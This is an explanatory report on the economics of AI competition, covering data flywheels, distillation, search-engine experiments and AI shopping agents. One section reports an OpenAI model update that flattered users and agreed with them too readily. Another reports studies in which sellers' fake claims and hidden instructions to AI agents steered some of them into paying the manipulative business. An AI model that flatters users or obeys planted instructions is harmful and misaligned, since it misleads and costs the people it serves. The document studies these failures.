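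Customers may stay with closed models only until the savings from switching are large enough. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models from the four leading American developers handled only 23 percent of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026, although their usage was still growing in absolute terms. This figure is not directly comparable with Nagle and Yue's 80 percent, which covers all closed models. The open-weight share was also already volatile. Demirer and colleagues found that it rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent in December after xAI released a popular, cheap programming model. Still, the 2026 figure suggests that the habits Nagle and Yue found in 2025 did not protect closed developers' share of traffic for long.

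### Routing and distillation

A company can also get most of the leading model's results even if no rival matches it. It can use a router, software that sends each request to one of several models based on the difficulty of the request or the price or speed of the models. Suppose a company has 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. A cheap model costs $1 per task and handles the easy ones perfectly, while the best model costs $10 per task and handles them all. Using the best model for every task costs $1,000, but sending the easy tasks to the cheap model reduces the total to $280.

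The router has to identify hard tasks in advance. If each hard task sent to the cheap model fails and costs the company $100, eight such mistakes cancel the saving. Routing therefore works best where difficulty is easy to judge or failures cost little. The developer of the best model loses the easy work but keeps the hard work, where its lead is worth the most.

Distillation lets a rival developer gain some of a stronger model's ability without repeating all the research behind it. The developer sends the stronger model a large number of prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In Sutton's account of sunk costs, a follower has to match the leader's spending to catch up, and distillation would let it spend less. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, says that if claims about distillation are true, open-weight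 models are largely free-riding on the closed developers' spending. How much distillation has contributed to these models is disputed.

Copying may also be getting harder. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* explains that developers could once train on a stronger model's complete answer. For programming agents, the most valuable ingredients are now the simulated environments where they practice and the prompts that set up their work, which closed developers can hide much more easily. If this is right, leads may last longer in agents' work than in ordinary question answering.

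### Lower prices and higher spending

Anthropic's prospectus warns that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". This would be commoditization, in which buyers choose on price because rival products are so alike. Yet total spending on AI has grown as prices have fallen. The analyst Azeem Azhar estimates in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript* that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar told AFP that even a 90 percent price cut would not shrink total spending if usage kept growing at its current pace.

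After a 90 percent price cut, usage has to grow tenfold to keep spending constant. Whether the lower price alone could cause that much growth depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1 percent. With a constant elasticity of 1.1, usage would grow 12.6-fold and spending would rise by 26 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, usage would only triple and spending would fall by 68 percent.

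Demirer and colleagues estimate a price elasticity of 1.1 for hosts of the same model, but much of that comes from customers switching hosts. They expect the market-wide elasticity to be substantially lower, at least in the short run. Spending has therefore probably grown more because companies found new uses for AI, which better models made possible, than because they responded immediately to lower prices.

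A growing market can make up for a shrinking lead. If the leader's advantage drops from $1 to 10 cents per task while the number of tasks grows twentyfold, the leader earns twice as much from that advantage as before. Falling prices alone therefore don't show that a small lead is no longer profitable.

Spending also remains much more concentrated than usage, as the Vercel figures showed. In 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that usage on OpenRouter was concentrated within particular kinds of work too. Programming, health and marketing were each about as concentrated as a market with two or three equal competitors. The market as a whole was less concentrated because different developers led in different fields, and the leaders changed often. None of the ten most-used models in December 2025 had existed that February.

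Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects the top closed developers to form an oligopoly like today's cloud companies. He thinks open-weight models will create more value overall, but that many companies will share the revenue. Such an oligopoly can exist even when leads are short, because two or three developers can keep most of the customer spending while taking turns with the best model. Each would have to keep investing to stay in the group, but a developer in second place for a few months could still earn a great deal.

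## Whether user data entrenches the leading AI system

Leads among frontier models have lasted weeks or months, but data from users could make them last longer. The leading product has the most users, their data help the company improve it, and the better product attracts more users. This loop is called a data flywheel. Unlike in an ordinary network effect, users benefit from one another only indirectly, through what the company learns from their data.

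The loop needs four things to happen.

1. Use produces data. The product has to record something that reveals how well it worked, such as which search result a person clicked, and the company needs permission to learn from it.
2. Data improve the product. The new data must contain something the company has not already learned.
3. Improvement attracts users. People have to notice the difference and care enough to switch.
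4. Rivals cannot obtain the same data or a good substitute. Otherwise they can improve just as quickly.

User data can improve a product and attract more users without tipping the market. Suppose a product gains 100 users, whose data improve it enough to attract 20 more, whose data in turn attract 4 more. If each group continues to attract a fifth as many users, the total levels off at 125. The product takes over the market only if each group attracts at least as many people as it contains.

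### Catching up on a learning curve

Whether a follower can catch up depends on how quality rises with data. In the table, the leader always has ten times as much data as the follower. On one curve, quality is 100*D*/(*D* + 10), where *D* is the amount of data, so it stays below 100. On the other, each tenfold increase in data adds 20 points, so quality has no upper limit.

| Follower's data | Leader's data | Leader's advantage with a ceiling | Leader's advantage without one |
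|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40.9 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 40.9 | 20 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 8.1 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.9 | 20 |

If the curve has a ceiling, the leader's advantage almost disappears once both companies have plenty of data. If it has no ceiling, the advantage stays at 20 points for as long as the leader has ten times the data, even though returns are diminishing. On either curve, a one-time head start of 1,000 units of data eventually makes almost no difference if both companies then collect data at the same rate.

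A follower can learn from user data only if it keeps some users. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models a market in which it may have none, because customers are all alike and all buy from the same company in each period. Customers value a company's product at a fixed amount plus an amount that grows with the number of customers the company has already served. Each company can sell below cost to win customers whose data will improve its product later.

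If two companies have the same learning curve and their products are equally good apart from the data, the one with more data wins and keeps winning. But an entrant that will eventually learn more can overtake an incumbent. Suppose an incumbent's product is worth $10 a year to each customer and has stopped improving. An entrant's product is worth $4 in the first year, $8 in the second and $12 from then on, provided it has customers to learn from. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, the incumbent's product is worth $100 per customer over all future years and the entrant's is worth $108.40. The entrant wins from the start, although in the first year it has to charge at least $6 less than the incumbent. If a dollar next year is worth only 50 cents today, the totals are $20 for the incumbent and $14 for the entrant, and the incumbent keeps the market.

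This result assumes that the entrant can afford its early losses and that everyone knows both learning curves in advance. A real entrant may struggle to convince investors that its product will be worth $12 when it is still worth $4.

### Learning about everyone and learning about one person

Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning across users from learning about an individual user. Google Maps learns across users, because each driver's data improve the traffic predictions everyone sees. A Nest thermostat learns one household's preferences, which makes it more useful to that household and harder to replace. An AI assistant's memory of its user has the same effect.

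The condition for winning the market is the same whether a product learns from all its users' data or improves for each user only from that user's own data, but the winner earns less in the second case. Customers then know that a stronger rival would lead to better offers later, so the winner has to charge less to attract them.

A product that learns in both ways can create a true network effect. Customers who expect switching to become harder want to start with the product that others will choose, because other customers' data will keep improving it. But Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning* that data-based network effects are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in.

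### When data make improvement cheaper

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. In their model, two companies take turns investing in quality, and user data reduce the cost of further improvement. A company whose share of customers was *D* in the previous period pays the following to raise its quality by *x*:

*γx*²/2 + *αx*(1 − *D*)

Here *γ* measures how hard improvement is in general, and *α* measures how much data help. If the leader's quality exceeds the follower's by Δ, the leader's market share is (1 + Δ)/2, so it has every customer when the gap is 1.

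If *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.8, and each company considers only the current turn and earns 1 from serving the whole market, an extra unit of quality is worth 0.5. A leader with 60 percent of the market improves its quality by 0.18, the point at which further improvement would cost more than 0.5 per unit, and its share rises to 69 percent. The follower's costs would now start at 0.55 per unit, so it does not invest. The leader's share reaches 82, 99 and then 100 percent over its next three turns.

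Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that, given enough time, the market tips for almost any initial difference in quality. Neither company then has much reason to innovate, because the leader can match any improvement by the follower at lower cost. The follower cannot remove this cost disadvantage by hiring the leader's engineers, because the data stay with the leader.

The result holds only if the leader keeps its data to itself and quality has no ceiling. With a ceiling, the follower can catch up. The model also leaves out diminishing returns to data: it assumes that going from 80 to 90 percent of the market reduces costs as much as going from 10 to 20 percent. If a company learns most of what it needs from its first few users, the leader's cost advantage should be much smaller.

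### What Google's data would do for Bing

The best measurements of a data flywheel come from web search. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 2,354 desktop users, 96 percent of whom did most of their searches on Google. A browser extension recorded their searches and clicks.

When the researchers asked one group of Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2 percent chose Bing. They offered other Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58 percent switched. A third of those who switched kept using Bing when they were free to choose again. Many said it was better than they expected, so part of Google's lead came from people who had never properly tried Bing.

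The researchers also tested how much users cared about quality by reversing the order of Bing's results for some of them. This reduced Bing's market share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 9 points. Most users did not leave when the results were deliberately made worse.

To measure the value of data, Allcott and colleagues took 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and followed them for a year. They measured quality by the share of searches in which people clicked the top result. Each doubling of the number of past searches for a term raised this share by about the same amount. They estimate that access to Google's data would raise this share on Bing from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

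In their simulation, giving Bing these data leaves Google with 88.9 percent of US desktop searches. They also simulated a market in which users know the quality of both search engines, pay attention and can switch without effort. There, Bing gains 13.1 percentage points if its quality stays the same and 13.2 if the extra users' data also improve its results, so the feedback loop adds only 0.1 points.

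Allcott and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative. New search terms may not be typical, and the analysis has to extend the curve to terms with far more searches than most new terms received. Even so, a weak effect of data on quality and a weak effect of quality on users together produce a very weak feedback loop between the two largest search engines.

### Rare searches and small entrants

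Data seem to matter more for a company much smaller than Bing. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for 5,000 queries using between 0.1 and 100 percent of its data on past searches. People rated the results for a sample of these queries without knowing which search engine had produced them.

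Results for popular queries stopped improving with about 20 percent of Cliqz's data, when they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was still rising when all the data was used and remained well below Google's. Rare queries made up 74 percent of the traffic, so matching Google on popular ones was not enough to match it overall.

The method may exaggerate the effect for rare queries. Cliqz reduced its data by multiplying each count of past clicks by the chosen percentage and rounding down. A page with one click therefore dropped to zero at 90 percent, whereas a random 90 percent sample would usually have kept that click. Klein and colleagues consider their results conservative for other reasons, including that an algorithm trained on less data would probably also have been worse.

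A second experiment supports the view that smaller companies benefit from a leader's data. Sen (2024) describes how a smaller search company randomly chose which of more than 2.3 million users received search suggestions that drew on the market leader's data. Klein and colleagues report that removing the leader's data reduced clicks on suggestions by 4.6 percent, a modest loss of quality.

The results for Bing and Cliqz fit a curve on which more data help a lot at first and then less. Hagiu and Wright also consider an S-shaped curve, on which data help little until a company has a certain minimum. On either curve, a lack of data can keep newcomers out even when the largest company has little advantage over the second largest. User data therefore explain why there are few search engines better than they explain why Google is so far ahead of Bing.

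Regulators have nevertheless treated Google's data as an advantage that rivals should share. Under the Digital Markets Act, which the European Union has enforced since March 2024, dominant search engines must give other search engines access to query data. In September 2025 a US federal judge ordered Google to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data on how users interact with its results.

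The experiments suggest that data sharing would help a company like Cliqz more than Bing. Klein and colleagues consider it necessary for more competition, but probably not sufficient. In the simulation by Allcott and colleagues, Google's share fell by 15 percentage points when users had Bing as their default for two weeks and were then asked to choose a search engine. Sharing data did not change Google's share. Hagiu and Wright point out that sharing can also weaken competition in the short run, because an entrant that expects to receive the leader's data has less reason to cut prices to attract its own users.

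### What AI companies can learn from their users

Opinion is divided on whether user data protect AI companies from competition. Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data Layered Power* that market power increasingly comes from controlling how future data are generated, rather than from owning a large dataset. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that access to data is not currently a barrier in generative AI. It notes that developers trained many leading models on public data, but adds that larger models may need more human feedback.

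Developers cannot use all the data their customers produce. In 2025, OpenAI's policy was to train on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opted out, but not on data from business products or its API unless customers opted in. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats. If they agreed, it would keep the chats for up to five years. The change did not apply to business customers.

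A developer can therefore have many valuable customers and still receive little training data from them. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based sales, presumably mainly to businesses. Some of those businesses would probably leave if Anthropic started training on their data, given that Retool objected even to temporary storage.

Even when an AI developer has permission to use a conversation, the conversation may not show whether the answer was right. A user who stops replying may have solved the problem or given up. Programming provides clearer signals, because the developer can see whether a programmer accepts a suggested change.

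Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, uses this signal to retrain Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It rewards the model for suggestions that programmers accept and penalizes it for those they reject. In a September 2025 post, the company said Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next round of training took one and a half to two hours.

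Cursor reported that a new version of Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and still accept about 30. The main benefit would be having to dismiss about 49 bad suggestions instead of 70.

This is good evidence that user data can improve an AI product quickly, but weak evidence of entrenchment, because Cursor compared Tab with its own earlier version, not with a competitor's model. A rival with a tenth of the traffic would still get 40 million requests a day, which might be enough to learn nearly as much. Cursor's method also needs users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, so old data quickly lose their value. That fits Radsch's emphasis on future data, but it also means a company's advantage would fade soon after its users left.

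User data may help companies that build applications compete with the developers that supply their models, so the advantage may not go to the developer of the best model. For example, Cursor's customers can use models from OpenAI and Anthropic inside its editor, and Cursor sees which changes they keep. A company with several AI products can also use data from one to improve another, as Network Law Review explains, which would favor a company such as Google.

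### When users reward the wrong thing

More user data can also make a model worse. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor flattery because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. It said that this reward, together with other changes, had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update had also done well in tests with a small number of users, so OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off.

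Collecting more ratings would not have solved this problem. A larger sample reduces random error, but if users consistently rate flattery too highly, a million ratings will be as biased as a thousand. A developer with fewer users and better ways of checking answers could have trained a better model.

But a flywheel can work if the product becomes more attractive to its users, even if it doesn't become better for them. If people had kept choosing the flattering model, their ratings could have made it more popular and less accurate. OpenAI withdrew the update because users and its own staff objected, which suggests that flattery this obvious does not attract people for long, though milder flattery might be harder to notice.

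### Training data without users

A leader's user data are worth less if rivals can generate something similar. Rivals can train on synthetic data, which is text written by models, including answers collected through distillation. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) reviews studies in which models trained repeatedly on their own output first lost the rarer features of their original data and then declined in quality. Keeping the earlier data instead of replacing them, or mixing in enough real data, avoided this collapse. Synthetic data can therefore stretch a limited supply of human data but may not replace it entirely.

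Liu and Han also tested whether one dominant model makes others write more like it. They repeatedly trained eight small open models on a shared pool of text that the models had written. One model, Phi-2, wrote between an eighth of the pool, which is an equal share, and nine tenths. After five rounds, the other models were no closer to Phi-2's writing when it had a larger share than when it had an equal one. A share of nine tenths mainly slowed a change in style that all eight models were undergoing anyway.

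This gives some reason to doubt that a leading developer could make rival models resemble its own just by filling the web with text. It provides little evidence about entrenchment, since the study measured style rather than quality or sales. The models were also far smaller than frontier models, and each restarted from its original state in every round, so Phi-2's influence could not accumulate.

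Simulated environments are a more promising substitute for user data. A developer can give a model programming tasks and run tests on its answers, or have it operate a copy of a website and check whether it completed an order. Each attempt produces feedback, as each suggestion does in Cursor, but the developer needs computing power and well-designed tasks instead of customers.

Where such environments work well, a rival with enough money can make up for having fewer users. The leader's advantage then depends more on spending, as in Sutton's account of sunk costs. The environments work best for tasks that can be checked automatically and less well for tasks that only a person can judge. User data would still help a developer decide which tasks to simulate, though requests from a modest number of customers might be enough.

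## AI assistants that recommend one product

A shopper can compare dozens of products on a retail website but may get only one recommendation from an AI assistant. If many shoppers follow the assistant's recommendation, its first choice could win most of the sales even when the runner-up is almost as good. The companies that gain or lose here make ordinary goods, such as watches and staplers, rather than AI models.

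Suppose an assistant scores every product for quality, *q*, and recommends each one with a probability proportional to exp(*bq*). If shoppers always take the advice, product *i* has this share of sales:

exp(*bq*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*bq*ⱼ)

The number *b* measures how strongly the assistant's choice depends on the scores it gives products. At *b* = 0 the assistant picks at random, and as *b* rises it picks the top-scoring product more reliably. The table shows one product's share when it competes with nine others, all equally good.

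| Lead over the other nine | *b* = 1 | *b* = 10 | *b* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 23.2% | 94.3% |
| 0.2 | 11.9% | 45.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 13.0% | 69.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 14.2% | 85.8% | over 99.9% |

Returns to quality in this model are convex only until the product has half the sales. At *b* = 10, the third improvement of 0.1 adds 24 percentage points and the fourth adds 17. At *b* = 50, the first adds 84 points and the second adds fewer than 6. With a sharp assistant, getting slightly ahead is therefore very valuable, but the leader has little reason to improve further unless rivals are catching up.

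Concentration also depends on whether assistants rank products the same way. Suppose ten equally popular assistants all have *b* = 50, but each scores a different product 0.1 above the rest. Each assistant sends 94.3 percent of its users to its top-scoring product, yet every product gets 10 percent of total sales.

### How sharply assistants choose

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that showed eight real Amazon products in two rows of four. They gave an AI agent a screenshot and told it to find a good product for a typical person and put it in the cart. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, randomly changing positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored". They then fitted a choice model of the kind described above.

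With quality measured in customer-rating stars, *b* was 4.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.3 for GPT-4.1. An extra 0.1 stars would raise a product's share from 10 percent to between 15 and 20 percent.

A small lead in rating can decide which product the agents choose when the products are otherwise identical, but it can matter much less when brands, prices and features differ too. In a separate test, one of eight otherwise identical listings had a rating 0.1 stars higher than the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it every time, GPT-4.1 chose it 85 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 71 percent of the time. The last two figures correspond to *b* values of about 37 and 29.

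*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports a more extreme example from skincare, in which three commercial models recommended well-known brands 100 percent of the time when all products had the same specifications. The brands' position was not secure, however, because their dominance disappeared when a competitor's rating was less than 0.1 stars higher.

Shoppers can change *b* through their instructions. Under the general instructions, a 10 percent price cut would raise a product's share with GPT-4.1 from 10 to about 12 percent. With instructions from Allouah and colleagues to ignore position and prioritize price, the same cut would raise the share to about 23 percent. If assistants follow such instructions, the leading seller would find it harder to charge more, so winning most of the sales might not bring a superstar's income.

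### Whether assistants agree

Different models favored different products. When the researchers shuffled eight fitness watches 1,000 times without changing anything else, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25 percent of the time. If each AI model served a third of all shoppers, the watch would have about 32 percent of sales, still more than twice an equal share of 12.5 percent. Some stapler brands got no sales.

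A model update can also change which products AI assistants favor. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, a Kenmore washing machine's share fell by about 26 percentage points and a different office lamp became the most popular, although the products had not changed. In the December 2025 revision of their paper, Allouah and colleagues still report that agents often concentrate on a few products and ignore others, and that model updates can drastically change market shares. A poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, from the same team, includes results for newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

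In these experiments, an assistant makes a single choice among eight products on one page, without reading product pages or choosing for a particular customer. Real markets can change in response to assistants' choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which AI agents' choices affect prices, capacity and ratings. The agents' choices were extremely concentrated on the first day, but whether this lasted depended on the rules of the market. For example, a popular carrier can run out of trucks, and then even an assistant that ranks it first has to send customers elsewhere.

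Many assistants name several options. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) describes the typical answer to a buyer's question as a short list of brands. A shopper who gets three names still has to choose among them, so first place matters less. The difference between third and fourth place may matter more, because the fourth brand does not appear.

### How assistants could help niche sellers

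An assistant can recommend one product to each person without concentrating sales if it knows what suits each of them. Suppose a general-purpose running shoe is worth $60 to everyone, while each of ten specialized shoes is worth $100 to a different tenth of runners and $20 to the rest. All the shoes cost the same. If runners can't tell which specialized shoe suits them, picking one at random is worth only $28 on average, so they all buy the general shoe. An assistant that can match runners to shoes sends a tenth of them to each specialized shoe, and the general shoe no longer sells.

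*Search, Design, and Market Structure* (2012), by Heski Bar-Isaac, Guillermo Caruana and Vicente Cuñat, models how sellers respond when searching gets easier. Each seller chooses between a broad design that most buyers find acceptable and a niche design that some love and others dislike. Easier search makes buyers more willing to keep looking for a close match, so more sellers choose niche designs. The best sellers keep broad designs, and both they and niche sellers can gain customers from sellers in the middle. Prices may even rise, because buyers will pay more for a product that suits them.

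Whether AI assistants have this effect depends on how much information they have about both the buyer and the lesser-known sellers. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, cite evidence that giving agents different user profiles can make their choices more varied. Niche sellers most need to reach buyers with unusual preferences, but the paper also cites evidence that agents follow user profiles inconsistently, especially when the preferences are unusual.

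*The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that almost all the AI search services it tested recommended market leaders disproportionately. Turning off web search made no difference, which suggests that the preference comes from the model's training. Describing a particular kind of buyer was the only change that weakened this preference.

*Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) audited more than 37,000 answers and found that the models readily recommended prominent sellers but very rarely recommended the least-known ones. It also cites a study in which recommenders based on language models favored popular items less than traditional recommenders did. Both results could be right, since a model may spread its recommendations among moderately known sellers and still leave out the obscure ones.

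### Popularity that feeds on itself

Economists and sociologists debated similar effects long before AI shopping assistants existed. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar modeled recommenders that suggest products based on other people's purchases. Such a system can lead each person to buy a wider range of products while making sales across the market more concentrated. Suppose four readers each buy a different obscure book, and a recommender then persuades all four to buy the same bestseller too. Each reader now has two books instead of one, but a single title makes up half of all sales. This happens because the system has little data on obscure books and so rarely recommends them.

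Hosanagar and Dokyun Lee later tested this in a randomized experiment on a retailer's website. Recommendations based on other customers' behavior increased sales of niche products, but increased sales of popular products more. A niche seller could therefore earn more while losing market share.

Popularity can also depend heavily on chance. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). About 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

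The download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the website listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs, judged by downloads among people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. But one song of middling quality came first in one world and 40th in another. This is strong evidence that a market can produce stars without superior talent, as Adler argued, although quality still limited the effect of luck.

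AI assistants could create a similar loop through customer reviews, since a product with more reviews sells more and so collects more reviews. Based on figures from Allouah and colleagues, this loop would probably be too weak to tip a market by itself. Doubling a product's reviews multiplied its sales relative to each rival by about 1.67 with GPT-4.1 and about 1.33 with Claude Sonnet 4. If every product gets reviews from the same fraction of its buyers, a product with twice as many reviews as an otherwise equal rival gains new ones less than twice as fast, so its relative lead shrinks. A shop could still strengthen the loop by showing bestsellers first.

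### When the first offer wins

Some agents may not look for the best product. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study agents on both sides of a sale. Customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors, asked about prices and amenities, and paid for an order, while businesses' agents answered them. A purchase counted as successful only if it met all the customer's requirements.

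When several businesses made offers, the assistants took the first one 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely took the third. In the mildest case, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. They interpret this as satisficing, meaning that the assistants accepted the first adequate offer instead of comparing offers.

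If the offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing by taking the first one, so this test does not show that the agents chose badly. But in another experiment, when the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit, minus what they paid, fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses produced poor early offers, which the agents then accepted.

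This weakness depends on how the market works. When the assistants started with the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. A platform could also make agents wait until all the offers have arrived. Without such a rule, a restaurant with a slightly faster agent could far outsell one with better food.

### Rewards for quality and rewards for a high score

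In the choice model, sales depend on the assistant's score, which may differ from true quality. A higher *b* increases the reward for anything that raises the score, including tricks. *Incumbent Advantage* reports that authoritative marketing language, including invented clinical evidence, could help a skincare brand as much as 0.17 extra stars.

Suppose one of ten products is better than the rest by 0.1, but the seller of an ordinary product raises its score by 0.17 with false claims. At *b* = 1, the false claims matter little, since the better product gets 10.7 percent of sales and the falsely advertised one gets 11.5 percent. At *b* = 50, the better product gets 2.9 percent and the falsely advertised one gets 96.9 percent. An assistant that follows its scores closely can therefore give almost the entire market to the wrong seller unless those scores are very accurate.

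Allouah and colleagues found that a product's sales depended partly on its position on the page and how it was labeled. All three models chose products in the top row more often, but the best column varied by model. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row increased its sales about fivefold. A randomly assigned "Overall Pick" label raised a product's share from 10 percent to between 20 and 43 percent. Position still had an effect when the models were told to ignore it, and when a text list replaced the screenshot. Whoever controls the page could therefore sell the top positions and keep much of what sellers would gain from them.

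Sellers can also rewrite their listings for AI buyers. In another experiment, an AI model rewrote one product's title using only its real features. In three quarters of cases, the change had no statistically significant effect. But one mousepad gained 22 percentage points with GPT-4.1 and only about 5 with Claude Sonnet 4, so the effect of the same rewording can depend heavily on which assistant customers use. Some of this gain may be deserved, because a clearer title can help a buyer find the right product.

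Such gains may not last once competitors copy the strategy. In the skincare experiments, a measure of each brand's payoff from this kind of optimization fell from 0.802 to 0.007 when all brands adopted the same strategy. Brands that did not take part got no recommendations. Sellers may therefore have to spend money on optimization just to keep their place, and those who train their own agents to win customers could face the same problem.

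A shared assistant also makes manipulation more rewarding. People have different biases, so a misleading claim works on only some shoppers. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) argues that AI agents repeat the same bias across millions of purchases, which gives sellers and platforms a single, predictable target.

Better models may be harder to fool. When Bansal and colleagues gave restaurants and contractors fake awards, made-up customer numbers and hidden instructions to the AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and some smaller models often sent their payments to the manipulative business. But a model that resists obvious fraud can still be swayed by position or wording, because these involve no false statement for it to detect.

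### How much people buy through assistants

AI assistants could complete some purchases by late 2025, as Observer's *How A.I. Is Changing Black Friday Shopping Forever* (2025) describes. ChatGPT users could buy from some Etsy and Shopify merchants without leaving the chat, and Amazon's assistant could buy a product automatically when its price fell within a set budget. When OpenAI announced its checkout feature in September 2025, it said it ranked products by relevance and did not sell placement. When several merchants offered the same product, however, it could consider whether they supported its checkout, along with price, quality and availability.

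Shopping through AI was still growing quickly a year later. Adobe data in CBS News' *Cyber Monday was the biggest online shopping day of all time* show that American shoppers spent a record $15.6 billion online on Cyber Monday in 2026. They also followed 91 percent more links from AI services to retail sites than a year earlier, according to the same data. Over the holiday weekend, Shopify counted 6.6 times as many orders through AI channels as in 2025.

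These growth rates are a poor guide to the size of the market, because a rise from 1 to 2 percent of visits and a rise from 10 to 20 percent are both a doubling. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) notes that Adobe did not publish AI's share of visits or revenue. Adobe also sells a product that helps brands monitor how they appear in AI answers, so it benefits if retailers think this traffic is important.

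Independent data are less favorable. Adobe found that visitors from AI services were 72 percent more likely to buy than other visitors on Cyber Monday. But etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) reports that, according to the analytics company Quantum Metric, 3.01 percent of visits from AI services led to a purchase in the five days before Cyber Monday, compared with 3.82 percent of all retail visits. Automated shopping agents also placed far fewer orders than people. The two companies measured different days and probably different retailers, so both figures could be correct.

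The largest estimates use a much broader definition. Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, expected AI tools to influence $75.8 billion, or about 21 percent, of the $357 billion that people would spend online worldwide during Cyber Week 2026, according to etailment's *US-Weihnachtsgeschäft* (2026). Influencing a sale can mean much less than choosing the product. The year before, Salesforce had made a similar claim of 20 percent, or $67 billion. TechTarget's *At this juncture, AI's influence on e-commerce is still muddy* noted at the time that little outside data supported that claim, and quoted a Gartner analyst who thought that very few consumers used agents to fill their carts.

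The share of purchases that assistants decide limits how much market share a top recommendation can add. In the case with *b* = 50, a lead of 0.1 raises a product from 10 to 94.3 percent of assistants' recommendations. Its total market share then rises by about 4 percentage points if assistants decide 5 percent of purchases in its category, and by about 42 points if they decide half.

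## Which uses of AI have a single prize and which reward good enough

An assistant's recommendation can be worth a lot to a seller, but many deployers use AI agents for other work. A trading firm may get nothing for coming second, while a retailer gains little from answering a question about a late parcel exceptionally well. How much a deployer should pay for a better agent depends on which of these cases its work resembles.

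### Speed races on stock exchanges

High-frequency traders use computers to trade within millionths of a second, and much of this trading is a race. Suppose a trader has offered to sell 100 shares at £10.00, and news raises their value to £10.02. Every fast firm sees the news at the same moment and tries to buy at the old price before the trader can withdraw the offer. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the first firm makes £2 and the others get a message saying they were too late.

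*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races with records from the London Stock Exchange. Unlike public data, the records included failed attempts to trade, which showed who lost each race. Over 43 trading days in 2015, the average stock in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races took up 0.043 seconds of a stock's trading day but accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume.

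The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races were worth about £60 million a year in total in the United Kingdom and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Investors ultimately pay for this, because traders who post offers lose money in races and respond by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. The researchers estimate that this cost of trading would fall by 17 percent without races.

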